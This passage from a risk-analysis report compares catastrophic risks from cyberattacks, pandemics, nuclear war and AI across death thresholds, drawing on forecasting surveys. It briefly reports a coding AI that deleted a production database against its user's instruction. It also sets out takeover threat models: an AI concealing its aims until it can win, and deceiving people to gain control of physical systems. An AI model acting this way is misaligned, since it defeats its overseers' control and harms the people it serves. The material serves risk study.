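*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a direct route from the release of a biological or chemical agent to mass death. Deaths from cyberattacks are mostly indirect, and the attacks most reliably cause financial costs.

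The costliest cyberattack is probably NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. WannaCry, which struck a month earlier, cost up to $4 billion by one estimate and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals, cost its parent company about $3 billion. All three are far below the $100 billion damage threshold that Saeri and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute use.

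Victims of cybercrime reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024, while the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures projected a worldwide cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, more than 600 times as much. The FBI's total includes only reported losses, mostly in the United States. The projection covers the whole world, adds items such as lost productivity and damaged reputations, and relies on an assumed rate of growth. If the projection is right, and a definition of catastrophe adds ordinary crimes together, cybercrime would reach a $100 billion threshold every three or four days, although no single attack has ever done that much damage.

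Cyberattacks have caused few known deaths. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. If the attacks counted as one event, most of that range would pass a threshold of fifty deaths, but the low end would not. A million deaths is about 15,000 times the higher estimate.

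A cyberattack could most plausibly kill far more people by causing a long failure of power and water. Attackers have cut off electricity before, but the best-known case, in Ukraine in December 2015, affected about 225,000 customers for a few hours. Natural disasters give a better idea of what a long failure would do. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, parts of the island had no power for most of a year. A study by George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about 0.09% of the population.

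At that rate, a power failure across the whole United States would kill about 300,000 people. A million deaths would require 1.1 billion people to lose power for months. If everyone in the world lost power, about 7.5 million people would die, which is less than 1% of the deaths needed to reach a tenth of humanity.

The death rate in a failure of that size could be much higher, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, and other countries might not be able to send enough to a country that lost its whole grid. It could also be lower. The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, and an attack on software usually leaves most of the equipment intact, so engineers might restore power sooner. There is no good evidence about what happens when hundreds of millions of people lose electricity for months, so nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the deaths.

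A cyberattack could also kill people by causing an industrial accident, but single accidents seem too small. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam killed between 26,000 and 240,000, including deaths from the famine and disease that followed. Neither involved a cyberattack. An attack that set off a war between major powers could easily kill a million people, but the deaths would come from the weapons used in the war, so whether the event counted as a cyber catastrophe would depend on the attribution rule.

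### Takeover: few deaths, nearly everyone, or something between

Some people who worry about AI takeover expect it to kill either very few people or almost everyone. They reason that an AI system too weak to win would do better to hide its aims, since people would shut it down after an open attempt. An AI strong enough to win could continue past the first million deaths because nobody could stop it. If so, few attempts would kill between a million and several billion people.

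Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI that took control would probably keep it, so it could take as long as it liked to kill people, even with simple technology. The argument establishes that such an AI could kill everyone, but not that it would want to. An AI that took control and left people alive would belong at the low end of the curve, alongside attempts that failed at once.

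Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide loss of control into three degrees in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but still possible to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The line between the first two is at about $1.4 billion in damage, the American government's 2011 threshold for a nationally significant cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

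Deviations have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. To learn how bad larger incidents might be, they reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost.

| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
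| Human extinction | 4 |
| Failure of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| Large-scale war | 1 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Manipulation of people | 1 |

The estimated costs run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 scenarios do not end in extinction, so the literature on loss of control includes outcomes between near misses and total destruction. But the number of published scenarios doesn't indicate how likely each outcome is. Stix and colleagues also note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate, and they leave out disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain. They measure harm in dollars, so their scale doesn't show how many of the eight would kill a million people.

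The two views partly concern different events. The argument for extreme outcomes assumes an AI that plans ahead and chooses when to act. Stix and colleagues include malfunctions, in which a system has no hostile goal and no reason to wait until it can win. A malfunction in a power grid or a weapons system might kill many people before engineers stopped it.

The difference could affect the ranking. In the worked example, misaligned takeover has a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 0.6% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. If an analyst widens the category to include bounded incidents with an additional 1% chance of killing a few million people, the probability at a million deaths doubles to 2%, but the probability at a tenth of humanity stays at 0.6%. If the bounded incidents added more than two percentage points, loss of control would rank above biological misuse at both thresholds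 instead of only at the higher one.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explained its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, and set aside whether it would try.

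RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

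The team found extinction by pathogens harder to rule out. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. Vermeer calls a pandemic "a plausible extinction threat". The report is more cautious in the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), although the study was not a wargame. In those passages, the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out.

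The third case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide alone would not do. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" but finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Somebody would have to organise production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring.

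In all three cases, the team thought an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer notes that developers have already seen AI systems that are capable of deception, but this is relevant to only one of the four requirements and mainly affects whether an attempt could begin. Operating without human maintainers may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the power stations and data centres that an AI depends on would probably fail as society collapsed.

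RAND's findings concern only human extinction. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would be six times the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not meet RAND's standard. RAND also notes that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, and that an attacker might combine several methods, so the chance of extinction could be higher than separate studies of each method suggest.

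The Existential Risk Observatory's point about time is a more serious objection. An AI needs secrecy only while people can still stop it. After a successful takeover, it could openly order the production of whatever it needed and keep its human maintainers alive until machines could replace them. Two of RAND's four requirements would then be much easier to meet, and the chance of extinction would depend mainly on whether the AI had any reason to cause it.

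## Forecasts at a million deaths, a tenth of humanity and extinction

Records of past epidemics, losses from cyberattacks and arguments about what a hostile AI would want are too different to compare directly. Forecasters can make the risks comparable by estimating the probability of each one at the same set of thresholds. Their estimates show the effect of the threshold only if mostly the same people answer at each one.

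Combining forecasts from separate studies can give absurd results. In a study of nuclear risk covered in PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that a nuclear event would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The five extra years can't plausibly explain why the far deadlier event has the higher probability. The two panels probably had different views of nuclear war.

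### The 2008 Oxford survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal questionnaire from a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The table shows the median answers. Two rows concern molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines atom by atom.

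| Source | Deaths included | 1 million deaths | 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotech weapons | Not specified | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | Total | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | Total | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | Single biggest | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | Total | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotech accident | Single biggest | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
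| Natural pandemic | Single biggest | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | Total | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight sources at a million deaths, joint fifth at a billion and joint first at extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second at a million deaths to seventh at extinction. An engineered pandemic is three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. AI therefore becomes the more likely of the two somewhere above a billion deaths, which was about 15% of humanity in 2008.

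AI moves up the ranking at higher death thresholds because its probability hardly falls. Taken literally, the medians imply that half of the AI disasters that kill a million people would go on to kill a billion, and that all of those would end in extinction. This is close to the view that a takeover would kill either few people or almost everyone. But people choose round numbers when they guess at such probabilities, and a median of 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction doesn't mean that each participant gave the same answer for both.

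The rows don't all count deaths in the same way. The AI row adds up all deaths from superintelligent AI before 2100, while the row for engineered pandemics covers only the deadliest one. Adding the smaller engineered pandemics could only put AI further behind at a million deaths, so this difference doesn't explain why it trails there. The figure for war is as high as 98% partly because it covers all wars, and nine decades of wars can easily kill a million people in total even if no single war does. The rows also overlap, since the war row includes nuclear wars.

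Blank answers are a bigger problem for AI's position. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out, although they thought some may have meant zero. Suppose nine people answer a question and four others skip it because they think the event is impossible. Counting those four as zeros lowers the median from the fifth-lowest of the nine answers to the third-lowest. Participants were probably most tempted to skip questions about technologies that did not exist yet, so counting blanks as zeros could lower the estimates for AI and nanotechnology more than those for war or disease.

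Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They do not report how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do. They also mention the unpacking bias, people's tendency to give a higher total when a risk is broken into parts. Still, anything that raised all the AI answers by the same factor would not change the shape of the AI curve, which is what moves AI up the list.

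### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, debated and revised their numbers. Each team also wrote a summary of the best arguments on each side. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked any time soon, the institute scored the long-range questions partly by how well people predicted other participants' answers. Karger and colleagues reported in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 that neither superforecasters nor experts did much to change the other group's forecasts.

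The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the wording of the nuclear questions in the tournament (XPT). The 10% threshold covered "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons", so several strikes within five years could count together. Terrorist attacks also counted, but accidents at nuclear power stations did not. The extinction question had no five-year limit. An extinction by 2100 would almost certainly meet the 10% threshold first, because losing just under a tenth of humanity every five years from 2022 would still leave about a fifth of it in 2100.

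Hadshar lists the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the second figure by the first, as a rough guide to how likely a catastrophe from that source is to end in extinction.

| Source | More than 10% of humanity | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
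| Asteroids and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is five times as likely to cause extinction. The order reverses because the ratio of extinction risk to the risk of killing a tenth of humanity is nearly ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. Two smaller reversals involve natural pathogens. They are slightly more likely than engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity but much less likely to cause extinction, and they also fall behind asteroids and similar causes at the extinction threshold.

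In these forecasts, AI is 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. If the ranking reverses at all, it does so below a tenth of humanity. In the 2008 survey, it reversed above a billion deaths. The two groups therefore agree that AI's risk rises relative to that of pathogens as the threshold increases, but disagree about where AI takes the lead.

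The extinction forecasts are less consistent than those for a tenth of humanity. At a tenth of humanity, the forecasts for the five sources add up to about 8%, close to the 9% that superforecasters gave for any cause. At extinction they add up to 0.47%, less than half of the forecast for any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some of the gap may come from causes that are not on the list, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on an exact ratio such as 38.

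### Why forecasters expected AI to go further

The teams' written summaries help explain the ratios. Many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take many attacks on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. They found extinction even harder to imagine, because the Northern Hemisphere would probably suffer most and people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands might survive.

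The median nuclear expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at 8%, twice the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of them causing extinction at 0.55%, seven times the superforecasters' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war. So even for one type of weapon, raising the threshold can make forecasts depend on a scientific question that mattered much less at lower thresholds.

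Some teams had similar doubts about AI. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people worldwide live in groups without outside contact. Either population would exceed the 5,000 survivors needed to avoid extinction as the tournament defined it. Another team thought a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote villages, and compared them to raccoons.

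Other forecasters replied that an AI might kill remote communities without looking for them. For example, it could remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Some thought it might invent weapons that nobody has imagined. On this view, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction depends more on whether the AI changes the environment everyone lives in than on how hard the last survivors are to find. People who find such changes far-fetched will probably put the ratio much lower than 18%.

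### Different experts and different dates

The reversal between nuclear weapons and AI appears in the superforecasters' medians but not in the experts'. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while the median nuclear expert gave nuclear weapons 8% and 0.55%. Each group was judging its own subject, but the experts from outside the nuclear field, who presumably included the AI experts, also gave nuclear weapons 8% at a tenth of humanity, and only 0.19% at extinction. AI experts therefore probably ranked AI above nuclear weapons at both thresholds.

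AI therefore leads by 1.5 to one at the lower threshold, if we compare the AI experts with the nuclear experts, and by more than five to one at the higher threshold. The higher threshold widens the gap but doesn't change the order. Accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer either group, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions.

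The date of the forecast matters as well. The superforecasters' medians were as follows:

| Source and threshold | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons, extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by each of the three dates. They rated nuclear weapons as ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI as three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. Forecasts for 2030 alone would have shown no reversal and might have suggested that the threshold doesn't affect the ranking. The superforecasters apparently thought AI was unlikely to be powerful enough to kill everyone by 2030, while the weapons for a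 nuclear war already existed.

### How the tournament handled pathogens

The figures for pathogens are harder to compare with the others because they come from a separate survey after the tournament. Williams explains that the institute kept these questions out of the main tournament because participants who wrote down their reasoning might have produced dangerous information. The institute put the questions in short surveys before and after the tournament, where participants gave no written reasons. The definitions were the same as for nuclear weapons and AI. More than 70 superforecasters answered the later survey, but only seven of the 14 biology experts did.

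Teams in the tournament had months to think about why a nuclear war or a hostile AI might fail to kill everyone, but they did not have the same discussion about a worst-case pathogen. They did discuss smaller biological attacks, and many doubted that governments or terrorists would want a weapon they couldn't aim. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but it is little help in estimating how many people would die if an attacker wanted to kill as many as possible.

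Superforecasters and the experts as a whole both ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear weapons at both thresholds. The seven biology experts were more worried, with a combined figure of 1.01% for extinction from natural and engineered pathogens. That was about 84 times the superforecasters' figure and higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But seven people can't represent a field, and one or two different participants could have changed the median considerably. Williams also notes that the institute recruited some of its experts for their interest in existential risk.

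### How newer models could change the order

Both the Oxford survey and the tournament predate today's AI systems. A follow-up survey gives some idea of how much that could matter. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% without the assumption, and the median for human extinction was 1% with it. For the AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%.

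The follow-up included no question about the death of a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters' 2.13% rose by the same factor, it would reach about 9.5%, and AI would rank above nuclear weapons at both thresholds. Even a doubling would erase the lead of nuclear weapons. A superforecaster who now expects such AI well before 2070 might therefore put AI first at both thresholds. This kind of update would not change the ranking at extinction, because it would only widen AI's lead there.

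Participants' spending choices did not simply follow the ranking of risks at the lower threshold. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answer gave the most to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, rather than as deserving the larger budget overall. Ranking risks by probability, at any threshold, is therefore different from ranking them by where the next dollar should go.

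### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a set of questions about global catastrophes that opened in 2018 and are still open. Their lower threshold is a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years, and their higher threshold, classed as near-extinction, is a fall of at least 95%. A fall in population is slightly harder to reach than the same number of deaths, because births partly make up for deaths. The world currently gains about 70 million people a year, so if births and other deaths continued as usual, a disaster spread over five years would have to kill about 350 million people more than the stated percentage.

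Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an early set of results, gave a 4.18% chance of a catastrophe from nuclear war by 2100, the same for biotechnology, and 3.99% for AI. For near-extinction, the estimates were 1.88% for AI, 0.29% for nuclear war and 0.17% for biotechnology. AI moved from last of the three to first, though it trailed by only 0.19 percentage points at the lower threshold.

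Newer forecasts come from separate questions, whose answers can be multiplied to give a rough probability at each threshold. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) had a median forecast of 35% in August 2025. If such a catastrophe happened, forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave AI a 25% chance of being the cause as of June 2026, and in the summer of 2025 they gave biotechnology 23% and nuclear war 22%. In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 30% chance of killing at least 95% of people, and one caused by nuclear war a 5% chance.

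| Cause | Cause of a catastrophe, if one occurs | 10% fall by 2100 | Chance of going on to 95% | 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 8.8% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 8.1% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | 0.9% | 49% | 0.43% |

Forecasters consider AI, biotechnology and nuclear war about equally likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity. But they consider AI nearly five times as likely as biotechnology, and almost seven times as likely as nuclear war, to cause near-extinction. Nanotechnology is the least likely of the five causes to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but about as likely as nuclear war to cause near-extinction, because forecasters think about half of nanotechnology catastrophes would kill nearly everyone.

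The table combines answers that different people gave on different dates, so it is weaker evidence than the survey or the tournament. Between 196 and 468 people answered each of the main questions. The estimated chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people rose from 22% in August 2025 to 30% three months later, which alone raises AI's last figure from 1.9% to 2.6%. Even the lower figure is more than three times the one for biotechnology.

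The scoring is also a poor incentive for accurate forecasts of the deadliest events. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* says that forecasters get almost no useful feedback on these questions, and reports a joke among them that it makes sense to bet against extinction, since nobody will be scored if it happens. If some forecasters took the joke seriously, the near-extinction figures would be too low. That would affect the figures for every cause, so it probably wouldn't explain why AI leads.

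### Comparing the step to extinction

The three sets of forecasts differ widely on how likely each disaster is, but less on which disasters would be hardest to stop once they had killed hundreds of millions of people. The next table compares the chance that a disaster killing roughly a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction or near-extinction. The figures for the Oxford survey and the tournament are ratios of medians, while the Metaculus forecasters answered the question directly.

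| Source | 2008 survey, from a billion deaths to extinction | Superforecasters, from 10% to extinction | Metaculus, from 10% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% | 30% |
| Engineered pathogens or biotechnology | 20% | 1.3% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | 10% | 1.9% | 5% |

AI has the highest figure in every column, from about four times the figure for engineered pathogens on Metaculus to fourteen times among the superforecasters. The AI experts' medians give a ratio of 25% for AI, between those of the superforecasters and Metaculus. The worked example with invented probabilities used 50% for takeover and 1% for biological misuse, which is close to the superforecasters on pathogens and more pessimistic than most of these forecasters on AI.

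These groups did not reach their views independently. The tournament's background material included earlier forecasts, and many participants in all three groups had probably read the same arguments about AI. Their agreement is good evidence that people who think about these risks expect AI catastrophes to be harder to survive, but weaker evidence that this expectation is correct.

The order of the medians can also differ from the order most forecasters would choose. Suppose three people give source A probabilities of 1%, 3% and 5%, and source B probabilities of 2%, 4% and 0%, in the same order. A has the higher median, 3% against 2%, but two of the three people think B is more likely. This may happen when medians are similar, as they are for AI, biotechnology and nuclear war on Metaculus at the threshold of a tenth of humanity.

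### Misuse and takeover in one category

None of these forecasts separates a misaligned takeover from misuse of AI. The Oxford questionnaire referred to deaths caused by superintelligent AI, and the tournament to extinction caused by AI. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Metaculus counts a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI systems. An attack with a virus designed using AI might fit that description. The categories for engineered pathogens don't isolate misuse of AI either, since they also include viruses that escape from a laboratory by accident and viruses made without AI.

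This could hide a reversal in the ranking of biological misuse and takeover between the two thresholds. Suppose that half of the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI consists of AI-assisted biological attacks, that these attacks have the same 1.3% chance of going on to cause extinction as other engineered pathogens, and that the superforecasters did not also count them under engineered pathogens. The total for engineered pathogens would then be about 1.9% at a tenth of humanity, against 1.1% for takeover, and 0.02% at extinction, against 0.37% for takeover. Biological risk would rank above takeover only at the lower threshold, although the published medians put AI ahead of engineered pathogens at both. If misuse made up only a tenth of the AI figure, takeover would lead at both thresholds. The published forecasts are compatible with either split.

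Neither the survey nor the tournament has a separate category for cyberattacks. The risks that respondents added to the Oxford questionnaire included a high-tech attack on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, but nobody gave it a probability. One tournament team imagined a military computer virus that improves itself, hides its progress from its makers and starts a nuclear war. A forecaster could reasonably have counted those deaths under AI, nuclear weapons or both.

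## Recent expert panels and AI forecasts at lower thresholds

More recent studies cover smaller disasters than the Oxford survey, the tournament and Metaculus did, and some treat AI misuse and misalignment as separate risks. They should therefore give a better idea of which source of risk ranks highest at the lower thresholds. Their main weakness is that only one of the four largest studies counts deaths alone, while the other three also count damage.

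### Misuse and misalignment at a million deaths

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons before each new round. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. According to MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They assumed that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks. The average number of points given to the "catastrophic" level is the panel's probability of catastrophe.

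The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the second column shows how many claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
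| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm people deliberately cause with AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it overlaps with both of the risks that matter most here. The closest category to misaligned takeover is "AI misalignment", in which 125 experts claimed expertise. They thought cost-effective mitigations would lower its probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, to 9%. The probability without mitigations is therefore about 17%, roughly four points lower than for weapons and cyberattacks.

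Misalignment doesn't appear in the table because its average severity is lower than that of false information, although its probability of catastrophe is about four percentage points higher. This reversal is small and comes from one study. It occurs because the average includes moderate harm, which false information already causes, while the probability of catastrophe covers only the worst outcomes. Some experts considered misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", and others thought it implausible with current AI systems.

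### Whether the intervals separate the ranks

The intervals show how much each average might have changed if Saeri and colleagues had recruited a different group of similar experts. The averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks are half a point apart, and their intervals are 10 and 12 points wide, so the study doesn't support ranking one above the other.

The gap between misalignment and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks is not much more convincing. If the average for misalignment is about as precise as the one for dangerous capabilities, which a similar number of experts rated, the gap of four points is only about one standard error, and gaps of that size often arise by chance. The first two risks are more clearly ahead of false information, by eight or nine points, or a little over two standard errors. These rough calculations treat each risk's raters as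 a separate group, although many experts rated several risks.

Even a large gap might come from the choice of raters. Each risk had its own group of raters, with 84 people who know about weapons and cyberattacks and 125 who know about misalignment, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own field. One question avoided this problem by letting all 272 experts choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. This supports ranking misuse high, but people may choose a risk because it's familiar or urgent, and the question had no threshold.

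The Delphi probabilities are means, which makes them hard to compare with those from other panels, most of which report medians. A minority of very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. If the Delphi answers had the same ratio of mean to median, the median for weapons and cyberattacks would be between 6% and 7%, compared with the mean of 21%.

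### How an event could count as catastrophic

Experts were instructed to use the highest level reached by any of the scale's ten kinds of harm, so a million deaths is only one of ten ways to reach the top category. Another is a collapse of infrastructure that leaves several countries without power. In April 2025, a blackout unrelated to AI hit most of Spain and Portugal for several hours and killed only a few people. If an AI-assisted cyberattack caused a similar blackout, an expert could reasonably call it catastrophic. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

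The experts' comments suggest that some reached the top category by adding up many small losses. One expert on false information wrote that even with all the money in the world, "I'm not sure anyone could keep it below $100B in 5 years". The same expert referred to a catastrophic level of $20 billion, a fifth of the amount in the published scale. Another predicted that discrimination by AI systems would cost more than $20 billion a year. Neither expert was describing a single disaster, which is what most people would understand by "catastrophe".

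Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes described in the top level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the 18% for power centralization partly covers much worse outcomes than the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization might rank higher on a scale that treated the two kinds of harm equally.

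The financial scale has a different problem, a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels. After a trial run, the researchers raised the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. A cyberattack five times as costly as NotPetya would do about $50 billion in damage and fall in this gap, so each expert had to decide where to put it.

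These choices affect the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across that level. The interval for false information includes values above and below 10%.

The definition is so broad that the panel's answers imply at least two of the 24 risks, on average, would reach the catastrophic level within five years. This figure comes from adding the probabilities, which were above 5% for all 24 risks and at least 10% for 18 of them. However, one event might count under several risks, and if the risks all tended to happen together, the chance that at least one occurred could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for that combined probability.

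The ranking also depends on what governments and companies do. With cost-effective mitigations, weapons and cyberattacks fall to 12%, now tied with environmental harm and still ahead of misalignment at 9%. Competitive dynamics drop from 16.6% to 7%. The thresholds are the same in both scenarios, so these changes come from the experts' views about which risks are easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

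### Fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

In its 2026 survey, Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about a very low threshold and a very high one. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35% for the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecasts for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The table compares them with the forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

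| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Raising the threshold from the lower level to the higher one cuts the 2050 forecast from 62% to 2%, a factor of 31. This effect is larger than that of assuming rapid rather than slow progress, which changes the 2050 forecast by a factor of five, or of forecasting to 2050 rather than 2030, which changes the forecast by a factor of about seven. The damage clause probably accounts for some of the 31-fold drop.

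Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Biological attacks presumably count as deliberate weapon use, so the panel seems to expect cyber misuse to cause an event of this size sooner or more often than biological misuse. In the worked example, cyber misuse also ranked above biological misuse when the threshold included a damage clause, but below it when only deaths counted.

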